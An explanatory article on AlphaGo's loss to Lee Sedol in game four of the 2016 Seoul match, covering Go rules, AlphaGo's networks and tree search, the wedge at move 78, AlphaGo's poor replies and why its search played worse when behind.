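# AlphaGo's collapse after Lee Sedol's move 78 in the 2016 match

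## AlphaGo and what was expected of it before March 2016

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go, built by DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company owned by Google. In March 2016 it played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, and won four games to one. It lost game four, on 13 March. AlphaGo was leading when Lee, with move 78, placed a stone between two of AlphaGo's stones. AlphaGo answered this unexpected move wrongly. Its own estimates still showed it ahead for several more moves, and when they fell it played a run of plainly bad moves, from move 87 to about move 101. It resigned after move 180.

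Three things about AlphaGo's failure need explaining: why it did not predict move 78, why it answered the move wrongly, and why it then played so badly. Accounts of the game often treat these as one event with one cause, but AlphaGo had several parts with different jobs, and an explanation of one failure may be irrelevant to another.

### The game of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing one stone on an empty intersection of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black goes first. Stones never move once placed, but they can be captured and removed from the board.

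Capture depends on liberties, the empty points directly next to a stone along the lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain and share their liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole chain comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called "eyes", is permanently safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Much of the fighting in Go is therefore over whether a group can connect to other stones of its colour, or make two eyes, before the opponent surrounds it.

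Go players compete for territory. Under the Chinese rules, which the Seoul match used, each player scores one point for every stone they have on the board at the end and one for every empty point those stones surround. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensation, called komi. In Seoul it was 7.5 points, and the half point prevents a draw. Black normally needs 185 of the board's 361 points to win. Professionals often resign long before the counting if they see no way to recover, and all five games in Seoul ended by resignation.

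In a position called a ko, the players could otherwise capture and recapture a single stone forever. The rules prevent this by requiring a player to move elsewhere before recapturing. The best such move is a ko threat, which threatens something so large that the opponent must reply. After the reply, the player who made the threat can recapture the stone. Players have a limited number of ko threats, and making one when there is no ko on the board usually wastes it.

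A wedge is a stone placed between two enemy stones to stop them connecting. It is risky because the enemy stones on both sides leave it few liberties. It works when the opponent cannot both capture it and repair the weak points around it.

Game records name each intersection by a letter and a number. The letters run from A to T, left to right, skipping I, and the numbers run from 1 at the bottom to 19 at the top, so the centre of the board is K10. Both players' moves are numbered in a single sequence, with odd numbers for Black and even numbers for White. AlphaGo played Black in game four, so move 78 was Lee's and move 79 was AlphaGo's reply.

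### How DeepMind trained the networks

A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, against roughly 35 and 80 in chess, so there are too many continuations to search them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the *Nature* paper that introduced AlphaGo, describes how the program reduces the search with two neural networks. One picks out promising moves to search, and the other judges a position without playing it out to the end.

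The policy network picks out promising moves. DeepMind trained this 13-layer network to predict the human player's move in 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server. The players had server ranks of 6 to 9 dan and were mostly strong amateurs. The input is a stack of 48 grids that record features such as where the stones are, how many liberties they have and how recently each one was played. The output is a probability for every legal move.

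On positions held back from training, the best such network gave the highest probability to the human's actual move 57.0% of the time. Other groups had reached 44.4%. This network averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board and took 55 milliseconds per position. AlphaGo played with a smaller network that was 55.4% accurate and took under 5 milliseconds. Because the search has to run the network constantly, the faster one won far more games.

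A move's prior is the probability that the policy network gives it before any search. It estimates how likely a strong amateur would be to play the move, though it is easily mistaken for a measure of the move's quality. The two usually agree, since strong amateurs mostly play reasonable moves, but a brilliant move that hardly any of them would find gets a low prior for the same reason that a silly move does.

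DeepMind then trained a copy of the policy network by having it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and after each batch of games the training procedure made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. Training took a day on 50 graphics processors and used about 1.3 million games. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the original, which imitated human players. Without search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time.

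AlphaGo's priors, which first indicated where to search, came from the network that imitates humans, even though the self-play network was stronger. Silver and colleagues tried both inside the search, and AlphaGo played better with the human-imitating one. They guessed that this was because people spread their choices over a range of promising moves, which gives the search the variety it needs, while self-play concentrates a network on the single best move. The self-play network influenced the search only indirectly, through the value network.

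The value network takes a board position and returns a number between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win). A value of $v$ means a winning chance of $(1+v)/2$, so 0.4 means 70%.

When DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's value network on complete human games, the network memorised them, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same final result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained it on more than 30 million new positions, each from a different game of self-play, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

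To generate each of those games, DeepMind had the human-imitating network play both sides up to a randomly chosen point, added one random legal move for variety, and had the self-play network finish the game for both players. DeepMind trained the value network to predict the result, so it learned to estimate who wins if the self-play network plays both sides from the current position. That is a decent approximation of the result under perfect play, but where a position depends on a tactical sequence that the self-play network usually misses, the value network will have learned from wrong results.

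AlphaGo also had a much cruder way of judging a position, called a rollout. It quickly simulated a game from that position to the end and counted the winner as evidence. A simple formula chose the moves by looking at small patterns of stones, using weights that DeepMind had fitted to 8 million positions from another server, Tygem. The formula matched the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network, so AlphaGo could finish a great many rollouts during its thinking time.

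### One cycle of the tree search

During a game, AlphaGo combines all this in a Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts at the position on the board and branches into possible continuations. For each move in the tree, the program stores the prior, the number of visits and their average result. It then repeats one cycle until it runs out of time.

The cycle begins with a descent. From the current position the program follows moves down the tree, and at each position $s$ it takes the move $a$ for which $Q(s,a) + u(s,a)$ is largest, where

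$$u(s,a) = c \, P(s,a) \, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result, between −1 and +1, of all earlier visits to the move. The second term, $u(s,a)$, is an exploration bonus. $P(s,a)$ is the prior. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried this move from this position, and the sum under the root, taken over all available moves $b$, is the total number of visits to the position. The constant $c$ sets the bonus's weight relative to $Q(s,a)$.

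Suppose the search has gone through a position 10,000 times and $c$ is 5. A move with a prior of 0.30 and 2,999 visits has a bonus of 5 × 0.30 × 100 / 3,000, which is 0.05. A move with a prior of 0.03 reaches the same bonus at 299 visits. As long as two moves show equal results, the search divides its visits between them roughly in proportion to their priors. A move with better results can get more than that share, because $Q$ gains weight as the bonus shrinks. But the better results only show after enough visits, and a move with a prior near zero may get hardly any.

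The descent stops at a leaf, a position at the edge of the tree. The program evaluates it twice and mixes the two verdicts:

$$V(s_L) = (1-\lambda)\, v_\theta(s_L) + \lambda\, z_L$$

$s_L$ is the leaf position. $v_\theta(s_L)$ is the output of the value network with weights $\theta$, and $z_L$ is the result of one rollout from the leaf, +1 or −1. The mixing weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 (value network only) and 1 (rollouts only).

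In the last step, called the backup, the program goes back along the path it took, adds one to the visit count of every move on it, and updates each move's average with the new evaluation. The next cycle then starts from the current board position, using the updated counts and averages.

AlphaGo adds the position after a move to its search tree only once the number of visits to that move passes a threshold. It then uses the policy network to assign priors to the opponent's replies and begins to compare them one by one. Until then, the search has an overall score for the move but no analysis of what follows it.

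Silver and colleagues give these settings for AlphaGo's match against the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015:

| Setting | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration constant | $c$ | 5 |
| Mixing weight | $\lambda$ | 0.5 |
| Visits before a move gets its own branch | $n_{thr}$ | 40 |
| Softmax temperature | $\beta$ | 0.67 |
| Virtual loss | $n_{vl}$ | 3 |

The program adjusted the threshold of 40 as it ran, so that new positions arrived no faster than the hardware could run the policy network on them. The softmax temperature rescales the policy network's probabilities before the search uses them as priors. While one thread examines a line, the virtual loss temporarily counts each move in it as having lost three extra games, which steers the other parallel threads toward different lines.

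AlphaGo's even split between the value network and rollouts came out of testing. On a single machine, the full program had a rating of 2,890 on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger side wins. With only rollouts, which are crude simulated games, its rating was 2,416, higher than the 2,177 it reached with only the more sophisticated value network. Mixing the two methods helps so much because they make different mistakes, so it helps less in a position that both misjudge.

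When its time for a move runs out, AlphaGo plays the most visited move, a choice less sensitive to outliers than picking the move with the highest average value. If those two moves differ, it searches for longer. It also searches while the opponent is thinking. Once the opponent has moved, it keeps the part of the tree below that move and discards the rest. The amount of analysis it already has therefore depends on how often the search had visited that move, and it has almost none for a move the search had rarely visited. AlphaGo resigns when the highest available $Q$ falls below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

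AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Its self-play training, the value network's targets and the rollouts all counted a win by half a point the same as a win by fifty, as +1. It would choose a line that won by half a point nine times in ten over one that won by thirty points eight times in ten, which can look careless to a human opponent. Ignoring the margin also affected how it played from behind.

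### From Fan Hui to Seoul

DeepMind first tested AlphaGo against other Go programs, and on a single machine it won 494 of 495 games. A larger version, running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, beat the single-machine version in 77% of their games. The larger version played Fan Hui in London from 5 to 9 October 2015. Fan had won the previous three European championships and was a 2-dan professional, on a scale that goes up to 9.

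AlphaGo won the match 5–0, the first game by 2.5 points and the other four by resignation. No program had beaten a professional before on the full board without a handicap. The players also played five informal games at a faster pace, with 30 seconds a move and no main thinking time, which AlphaGo won only 3–2. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match. Still, a 2 dan professional had beaten the program twice in one week, which was relevant to predicting how it would do against a 9 dan.

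DeepMind kept the match quiet until the *Nature* paper came out in late January 2016, and by then the program in the paper was out of date. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017), a paper about a successor, describes the version that played in Seoul as similar to the earlier one in most ways and lists the main changes. The value network learned from fast games played by the whole of AlphaGo, including its search, instead of games that the self-play network played without search. DeepMind repeated this procedure several times so that each round could build on a stronger player. Both networks were larger, with 256 filters in each layer instead of 192, and trained for longer. The program ran on 48 of Google's own chips for neural networks, called tensor processing units, which let it evaluate more positions in the same time.

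None of the listed changes concerns where the priors came from. The published search settings are from the Fan Hui match, and DeepMind may well have retuned them by March.

The 2017 paper rates the October version at 3,144 Elo and the Seoul version at 3,739. By the usual formula, a gap of 595 points means the newer program should win about 97% of games against the older one. DeepMind measured these ratings in games between programs at five seconds a move, and an advantage over an earlier version may not fully carry over to human opponents. Even if much of the gain did not carry over, the Seoul version was still stronger than the October version, which had lost two fast games to Fan.

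People making predictions in January and February could judge AlphaGo only by its October games. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported that experts thought Lee might still win. The European Go Federation's *In the “aftermath” of AlphaGo* reported that Chou Chun-hsun, a 9 dan professional and former world champion, had not expected a program to beat a professional until 2020. After looking at the five games, he gave AlphaGo no chance against Lee in March but thought it would reach the level of the top players by 2017. Amateurs mostly expected Lee to win too. In a forum poll for Go players, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), 80 of 113 voters picked Lee, 23 picked AlphaGo, and the rest thought it too close to call. The most popular forecast was 4–1 to Lee, while twelve people chose 4–1 to AlphaGo.

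Lee Sedol expected an easy win. DeepMind (2016) announced the dates and the venue on 22 February, and Lee told reporters that he would win 5–0, or 4–1 at worst, according to Engadget's *Go's world champ expects Google AI to lose its big match* (2016). He was less certain that he could do it again a year later, Youkyung Lee (2016) reported for the Associated Press in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*. The translator later corrected her story, which had first said that Lee Sedol placed AlphaGo a few levels below himself. He had placed it only slightly below, which made 5–0 a bold forecast. He was judging a program he had seen in five formal games against a much lower-ranked opponent.

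Lee's confidence had slipped by 8 March, the day before the first game. Someone had since explained the algorithm to him, and he now thought AlphaGo might have acquired human intuition to some extent, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*. He still expected to win the match, but he said at the press conference that he might not win 5–0 or 4–1 and ought to be a little nervous, as The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo* (2016) reported. He also called it "inevitable" that programs would eventually defeat humans at Go, according to AFP's *Go champ recalls defeat at hands of 'calm' computer* (2016).

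## 13 March 2016: the game up to AlphaGo's mistake

AlphaGo won the first three games. Lee resigned game one on 9 March after 186 moves, game two on 10 March after 211, and game three on 12 March after 176, according to *AlphaGo*, an online archive of the program's published games. In game one AlphaGo started a fight early and played much more aggressively than it had against Fan Hui, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. In game two its move 37, on the right side of the board, was one most professionals would not have considered, and Lee said afterwards that he had never felt he was ahead. In game three Lee returned to his own attacking style. When the attack failed he started a large, complicated ko, but AlphaGo still won. It finished with eight and a half minutes on its clock, while Lee had used up all his time, according to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*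 (Hassabis, 2016), a running account of the match by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

After game three, many professionals believed that AlphaGo was stronger than any human. An Younggil, an 8 dan professional who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru with its editor David Ormerod, said so. Observers also had reason to trust the program when they disagreed with it. During game two, the professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was winning, while AlphaGo's estimate of its own chances rose through the second half, and AlphaGo won. Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* (2016) noted that commentators had wondered whether some of AlphaGo's stranger moves were mistakes, but that they usually were not. Lee could no longer win the match, and his supporters now hoped for a single win, according to a report by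 Ormerod quoted in Durusau's *Lee Sedol “busted up” AlphaGo* (2016).

### Lee's plan

Game four began at one o'clock on Sunday 13 March in the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul. Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and strong amateur player, sat across from Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones. Each side had two hours, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds. A player in overtime loses a period each time he spends more than 60 seconds on a move. Lee used his two hours and two of the three periods, then played for nearly two hours on the last one, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016).

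Lee had White, and the first eleven moves were the same as in game two, when he also had White. They gave AlphaGo the two upper corners and Lee the two lower ones, with some early skirmishing at the bottom. At move 12 Lee played Q5 instead of R6, his move in game two. Physics Today's *AlphaGo AI wins contest against Go world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), relaying a Wired report, described game four as similar to an earlier game in which Lee had made a key mistake that he now avoided.

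Lee's strategy is called amashi in Japanese. The player takes secure territory along the sides and in the corners, lets the opponent build influence elsewhere, and later invades or reduces the area where the opponent is strong. Stones have influence when they face open space. They score little by themselves but make it hard for enemy stones to survive nearby, and the space may become territory if the other player cannot invade it.

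Michael Redmond, an American 9 dan professional who commentated in English on DeepMind's broadcast, discussed this strategy the next day with his co-commentator, Chris Garlock. Redmond compared Lee with Honinbo Shuwa, a nineteenth-century Japanese master known for jumping into huge areas of enemy influence and surviving there. Redmond thought Lee's approach was a little different because he kept taking profit and invaded only at the last minute. Lee had been trying this since game two, but it had not worked until this game (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*).

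The plan made some sense against AlphaGo, which in the earlier games had been very good at collecting small advantages and holding a narrow lead. According to Go Game Guru's commentary, Lee was aiming for an all-or-nothing fight, where that skill would count for less. If the invasion failed, he would probably lose by a lot, but a big loss counts the same as a loss by half a point.

By move 39 each player had roughly what this strategy calls for. Lee had strengthened his lower left corner, put a stone on the right side at R11, and won a good part of the left side in a fight from move 23 to move 39. AlphaGo came out of that fight with a line of stones from F9 up to G14, facing the centre. With its stones along the top at H16 and O17, this line marked out a very large area from the upper edge down into the middle of the board. Lee had more secure territory, and the game depended on how much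 of this area AlphaGo could keep.

### The invasion and AlphaGo's reply

Lee invaded at move 40 with N17, directly against the black stone at O17, and AlphaGo blocked at N16. Lee added M17, then J16 on the other side of the gap, and at move 46 he placed a lone stone at K13, closer to the centre.

AlphaGo did not attack any of these stones directly. At move 47 it played Q10, on the right side, next to Lee's stone at R11. Go players call this move a shoulder hit. The stone is placed diagonally above an enemy stone nearer the edge, to press it toward the edge. Move 37 in game two had also been a shoulder hit on the right side. Lee answered at Q11, the last move that commentators count as part of his invasion, and AlphaGo pushed inward along the middle of the board with P10, O11 and N12.

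Lee cut through this line at N11, and by move 68 he had isolated four black stones, at O10, O11, P10 and Q10. AlphaGo gave them up in exchange for a wall on the right of its central area, from M11 up through N13 to N16, and the initiative, which left it free to play anywhere. It played L9, which helped to close off the centre from below. Lee tried J9, and AlphaGo answered at K11.

The invading stones now had black walls on the left and the right and a loose barrier below them. Lee made three probing moves. G12, move 72, cut the left wall in two. G15 reduced the black chain at G13 and G14 to two liberties. F16 threatened to connect with Lee's stone at E17, and AlphaGo prevented this with F17, move 77. None of the probes provoked an error, but they left weak points in AlphaGo's position that could matter if a fight started nearby. A spectator of Redmond's commentary recalled that Redmond took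 move 77 for an attempt to keep things simple.

The commentators thought AlphaGo was ahead, and some had begun to regard Lee's position as lost. The American Go E-Journal wrote that AlphaGo had held a strong position through the first half of the game, and the news report *Human Go champ scores surprise victory over supercomputer* (2016) said that Lee had struggled early on. Lee said at the press conference that he had expected to gain something in the centre more easily and had begun to think he might lose again.

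### Moves 78 to 86

This was the middle of the board when Lee played move 78 at L11. B marks AlphaGo's black stones, W marks Lee's white stones, and the asterisk marks move 78.

```
      G H J K L M N O P Q R
14    B . . . . B W W . . .
13    B . . W . . B W . . .
12    W . . . . B B W . . .
11    . . . B * B W B W W W
10    . B . . . . W B B B W
 9    . . W . B . W . . . .
 8    . . . . . . . . . . .
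```

Lee's invading stones, including the one at K13, lie above the black stones at K11 and M11. His stones outside AlphaGo's area, at J9 and in the chain from N9 to N11, lie below them. The two black stones, which have a one-point gap between them, are therefore part of the barrier that keeps the invaders in.

Lee played move 78 at L11, wedging a white stone between the black stones at K11 and M11 so that they couldn't connect directly. The stone had two liberties, L12 above and L10 below. It looked as if it would soon be captured, with black stones on both sides and another at L9. Hassabis later said AlphaGo had put the chance of Lee playing there at less than one in 10,000.

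AlphaGo could have taken away either liberty immediately. A stone or chain with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. Black L12 would have put the wedge in atari from above, and Black L10 from below. The professionals and amateurs who later analyzed the game mostly discussed L10, and whether it would have refuted Lee's move is still unsettled.

AlphaGo, playing Black, put move 79 at K10, the centre point of the board, directly under K11. This prevented White from playing there and coming out underneath K11 toward Lee's stone at J9. But it took no liberty from the wedge at L11, which still had two, and it was Lee's turn.

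**Move 80, White M10.** This stone connected to Lee's chain at N10 and left the black chain that includes M11, M12, N12 and N13 with only two liberties, L12 and M13. Lee threatened to play L12 next, which would have extended the wedge upward and put the black chain in atari.

At move 81, AlphaGo, playing Black, took L12 itself, which removed the threat and put the wedge in atari, with L10 as its last liberty.

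Lee played **move 82 at K12**, next to his stone at K13 and against K11 from above, instead of rescuing the wedge. Go Game Guru's commentary singled out the move as strong. Lee now had two good continuations. If AlphaGo left the wedge alone, he could play L10 to save it, connect it to M10 and split AlphaGo's barrier for good. If AlphaGo captured the wedge at L10, it would join the two halves of the barrier, but Lee would have the next move and could bring his stones out on the other side of K11 through J11.

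**Move 83, Black N8.** AlphaGo attacked Lee's chain at N9 from below instead of playing either of the obvious moves. The chain, which now included M10, had three liberties left, at L10, M9 and O9. A black stone at O9 would have reduced it to two and given new liberties to the four stones that AlphaGo had abandoned, putting a group that Lee had relied on in danger.

**Move 84, White O9.** Lee took O9 himself, which gave his chain more liberties and left the four black stones with two, at P9 and Q9.

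**Move 85, Black P8.** AlphaGo approached from further out and still tried to make use of the four stones.

**Move 86, White P9.** Lee took one of their last two liberties and put them in atari.

```
      G H J K L M N O P Q R
14    B . . . . B W W . . .
13    B . . W . . B W . . .
12    W . . W B B B W . . .
11    . . . B W B W B W W W
10    . B . B . W W B B B W
 9    . . W . B . W W W . .
 8    . . . . . . B . B . .
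```

It was AlphaGo's turn, and Lee had two threats. He could capture four stones by playing Q9 or save the wedge by playing L10. AlphaGo had already given up the four stones, so losing them would matter less than losing four stones usually does. L10 was the serious threat, because everything AlphaGo had gained since move 47 depended on keeping the centre closed.

Before Lee's wedge at move 78, AlphaGo had given up territory on both sides of the board for a large central area with Lee's invaders shut inside it. By playing K10 at move 79, it let Lee strengthen his stones around the gap before it had dealt with the wedge. From then on, it could not both repair the barrier and keep the invaders in. Lee's centre group eventually broke out, according to a summary the user apetresc (2016) posted that day in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a discussion on a forum for Go players. The British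 Go Association's report says that Lee made the game close by breaking up the centre. Commentators did not put Lee in the lead until move 92, by which time AlphaGo had started to play badly. They also found nothing wrong with moves 83 and 85 in themselves, which suggests that the damage had been done earlier.

### What people said about move 78

Gu Li, a Chinese 9 dan professional commentating on the game, called the wedge a "divine move" and said he had not seen it coming. Redmond had not anticipated it either, and said after the game that it was "really brilliant" and had enabled Lee to win. Song Taegon, the Korean commentator and also a 9 dan, gave some of the credit to experience, saying that Lee could now read AlphaGo better and better understood how it moved. Commentators on Korean television had remarked more than once that Lee was playing differently than he would against a human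 professional.

The praise puzzled Lee. He told the press conference that move 78 was the only move, and that he had looked for others and found none. His remark fits the position, because with the centre closed he was losing, and an ordinary move would have lost more slowly. Solomon, in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, at first called the wedge a bluff, then withdrew the word as disrespectful, because a player who bluffs passes up a better move and Lee did not seem to have one.

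Some viewers doubted the wedge during the game. Kim Myungwan, a 9 dan professional commentating for the American Go Association, could not make it work against the right reply, and by the next day Redmond was convinced it should have failed. But the right reply was evidently hard for people to find during the game, too. An Younggil said he had not seen L10 while watching. One forum user found this odd, since putting a stone in atari is the first thing most players would consider.

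Another user asked why AlphaGo had missed what he called an ordinary type of wedge. The wedge is a standard technique in Go, and the human games used to train AlphaGo must have included many of them. A third user replied that this one was far from ordinary because Black already had a stone at M11. Wedging between two enemy stones usually makes sense if the wedge can connect to something or the enemy is short of liberties on one side. Here neither was obvious, and the move depended on weaknesses several points away.

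At the press conference, Lee named two weaknesses of AlphaGo. According to DW, he thought it had more trouble when it played Black. Daily Maverick reported that he also thought it had difficulty responding to certain unexpected moves, which led it into further mistakes. There is very little evidence for the first weakness, because AlphaGo had played Black only twice in the match and had won one of those games comfortably. The second describes what had just happened, though Lee had tried plenty of unusual moves in the earlier games without causing such mistakes.

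### Hassabis's messages and the 70% estimate

The public learned AlphaGo's own numbers from Hassabis, who posted on Twitter during the game. In his first message about the trouble, he wrote that Lee was playing brilliantly and that AlphaGo had thought it was doing well but "got confused on move 87", adding, "We are in trouble now." He later corrected the move number, saying that the mistake was at move 79 and that AlphaGo "only came to that realisation on around move 87". 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo* quotes both messages.

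In a further message, he explained that words like "thought" and "realisation" referred only to the output of the value network, which had been "around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87" (quoted in NPR, 2016). The 70% estimate indicated a comfortable lead but a far from certain win, and it roughly agreed with the commentators, who had also preferred Black before the wedge.

The correction matters because moves 79 and 87 went wrong in different ways. Move 79 was a bad answer in a position that the value network rated as good. At move 87 the network's estimate fell, and the move AlphaGo then played was the first of a series that even amateurs could see were poor. Someone who knew only the first message would look for the fault at move 87 and miss the eight moves before it, four of which were AlphaGo's (79, 81, 83 and 85).

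The 70% figure is also limited as evidence. It comes from the value network alone, whereas AlphaGo chose its moves using the whole tree search. Hassabis did not say what the search estimated, how far the value network's figure fell, or whether it had started to fall between moves 79 and 87. He was writing during the game, and he qualified both the percentage and the move number with "around".

One forum user had the impression that AlphaGo played K10 even faster than usual. Another, yoyoma, replied with a chart of thinking times, which showed that AlphaGo had spent its usual minute or so on move 79 and longer on move 87. So AlphaGo did not spend longer than usual responding to the wedge, although hardly any human player would have answered such a surprise at normal speed. The extra time at move 87 fits Hassabis's account of a sudden change. AlphaGo was built to extend its search when the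 most visited move was not the one with the best average result, and a sharp fall in the estimates for its preferred move could cause that mismatch.

After the game Hassabis stopped mentioning move 79. He congratulated Lee, who he said had "pressured #AlphaGo into a mistake", and predicted that people would discuss Lee's move 78 and AlphaGo's move 37 from game two for a very long time, according to the International Business Times' *Go world champion Lee Sedol scores first victory against Google's DeepMind AlphaGo* (2016). To yoyoma this looked like good public relations, because it shifted the emphasis from the program's error to its opponent's brilliance. The emphasis did change, but Hassabis never withdrew his comments about move 79, and he still spoke of mistakes at the press conference. He also said that DeepMind had come to Seoul to find AlphaGo's weaknesses. The team did not yet know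 why AlphaGo had made the mistakes, and that evening David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, and several colleagues went over the game with Redmond.

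## Moves 87 to 180: the poor moves and the resignation

At move 87 AlphaGo answered the smaller of Lee's two threats, playing Q9 to try to rescue its four stones on the right and leaving the centre open. It could not save those stones, and by move 101 it had added four more to the group.

### Four of the bad moves

Move 87, at Q9, gave the four stones a second liberty. If Lee had then played elsewhere, AlphaGo could have connected them to its stone at P8 and escaped. But Lee simply blocked the connection at Q8, which left the black chain with one liberty again. AlphaGo kept running with R9 at move 89, toward the edge and underneath Lee's stones at R10 and R11. Go teachers warn beginners against running with stones that can't escape, because each added stone makes the eventual capture bigger.

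Lee strengthened his own chain with O8, and AlphaGo captured the wedge with L10 at move 91, which it could have done at move 83, 85 or 87. Lee went round the other side with J11 at move 92, and by then he was ahead, according to Go Game Guru's commentary.

The urgent area was now around J10, between J11 and Lee's stone at J9. A black stone there would at least have contested his way out. AlphaGo instead played **move 93 at S9**, on the far right. This brought the trapped chain up to seven stones and four liberties, while the white chain next to it had only two, so Lee could not safely ignore the move. He played P7, which captured the stone at P8 and gave his chain the room it needed. AlphaGo could have used that stone to reduce Lee's territory in the lower right, but now Lee had a wall there.

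AlphaGo played move 97 at C4, in Lee's lower left corner, between his stones at B4 and D4. The move threatened to connect to AlphaGo's stone at C6 and split the corner. Lee blocked at C5, which also put the new stone in atari. Go players call the possibilities left in a position aji, and they try not to use them up before they know which one they need. AlphaGo had some aji in this corner, and move 97 used up part of it without gaining anything.

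**Move 101, at T9,** added an eighth stone to the trapped chain, on the very edge of the board. Lee replied at S10. This was the right side afterwards:

```
      M N O P Q R S T
12    B B W . . . . .
11    B W B W W W . .
10    W W B B B W W .
 9    . W W W B B B B
 8    . B W . W W W .
 7    . . . W . . . .
```

The chain had two liberties before this exchange and two after it (T8 and T10), so AlphaGo gained nothing. It also lost S10 as a possible later ko threat against Lee's stones at R10 and R11.

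The refutations were so short that amateurs could see these moves were bad. For moves 87, 97 and 101, the correct reply was next to the stone AlphaGo had just played. In a message to a mathematics mailing list, *Lee Sedol wins game 4, humanity may not yet be complete toast*, Smith (2016) called a few of the moves totally stupid and added "even I could see that".

### From move 102 to the resignation

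Lee took J10 himself at move 104. An Younggil considered AlphaGo's next move, at L7 in the lower centre, the final losing move. Lee played G11, which put two black stones in atari and forced a reply, and then spread further down through the centre with K8, G8 and G7.

An's verdict implies that AlphaGo could still have saved the game after move 101. Smith guessed that Lee's winning margin was two to five points. If both are roughly right, the points AlphaGo lost in the collapse may well have affected the result.

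Go Game Guru praised AlphaGo's tactics from move 131 to move 141, when it played at B12, H5, P2, D6, Q2 and S14, all near the edges of the board. These moves weren't enough to catch up, and AlphaGo then made more poor moves. In *Wishful Thinking*, Anders Kierulf, who develops the Go program SmartGo, singled out move 161, at A12, as a threat as easy to refute as move 87. Lee answered it at the adjacent point, A11.

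Moves 175 and 177 wasted threats in the same way. AlphaGo's stone at P14 put the four white stones from O12 to O15 and the one at N14 in atari. Lee captured the eight trapped black stones, which gave his five a new liberty. AlphaGo then played back into the captured space at O11, threatening the same five stones, and Lee captured that stone too. The game contained no ko fight, but if one had started later, AlphaGo could have used these threats in it.

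The British Go Association report says that the strange moves looked like attempts to test Lee, and that they lost points. They were poor tests because Lee could answer them easily. He was in his last overtime period, while AlphaGo, by Smith's account, had used only about an hour of its time. Smith thought a top human player would have spent the spare hour preparing one or two difficult problems, then played the moves quickly so that Lee could not think during his opponent's turns. AlphaGo's search did not take the opponent's clock into account.

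AlphaGo resigned after Lee's move 180. Press reports said it was set to resign when its winning estimate fell below 20%, a level meant to match the point at which professionals resign. Silver and colleagues had published a threshold of 10%. DeepMind may have changed the setting, or someone may have misread the published rule.

Whichever threshold applied, AlphaGo played on for 93 moves after its value network's estimate dropped sharply at move 87. The search's own estimate, which determines when AlphaGo resigns, presumably stayed above the threshold for most of that time. That estimate looks too optimistic for a program that was behind against Lee Sedol and had little room left on the board to recover.

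### Why being behind made AlphaGo play worse

AlphaGo's published design has no separate playing style for losing positions. The search maximised the chance of winning throughout the game, and the same rule gave worse moves when that chance was low. Engadget's *Google AI finally loses to Go world champion* instead described AlphaGo as adapting its playing style once it recognised the mistake.

Kierulf's explanation starts with moves that make a threat the opponent can easily answer. The search finds the answer, but it also tries continuations in which the opponent plays elsewhere, and in some of those the threat succeeds. Because the program averages the results, these successes raise its estimate for the threat, even though exchanging the threat for its answer makes the position slightly worse.

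A small example with invented numbers shows why this does more damage when the program is behind. Black can play a sound move or make a threat, and the table gives Black's chance of winning in each case.

| Black's position | Sound move | Threat, White ignores it | Threat, White answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | 8% | 80% | 5% |
| Ahead | 80% | 99% | 70% |

If White ignores the threat in 10% of the simulated continuations, the threat scores 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 5% = 12.5% when Black is behind, which is more than the sound move's 8%. When Black is ahead, the threat scores 0.10 × 99% + 0.90 × 70% = 72.9%, which is less than the sound move's 80%. An opponent who always answers the threat leaves Black worse off in both cases, but the program plays it only when behind. With these numbers, the threat scores higher than the sound move if more than 4% of simulated opponents ignore it when Black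 is behind, or more than 34% when Black is ahead.

This would explain how AlphaGo played so well for three games with the same flaw in its search. While it was ahead, a sound move already won most of the simulated games, so careless play by the simulated opponent could add few wins.

9to5Google quoted a similar account from Mile Gu, a professor at Nanyang Technological University, who argued that when AlphaGo is losing, it tends to choose moves that reverse the game unless the opponent plays at exactly the right point. Human players also set traps when they are behind, but a good trap has an answer that is hard to find. In a simulated game, a trap's success depends on how often a crude formula happens to choose the answer, so a trap can often succeed there even if every amateur would see its only good answer at once.

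More search should reduce the problem. Once the program has compared White's replies, it visits the right one most often, and the share of careless replies shrinks. In the example above, the program would no longer favor the threat once that share fell below 4%. But the early visits stay in the average, and the exploration bonus keeps sending some visits to the wrong replies. Kierulf had AlphaGo's moves but not its visit counts, so he could not tell how much of the error remained after a minute of search.

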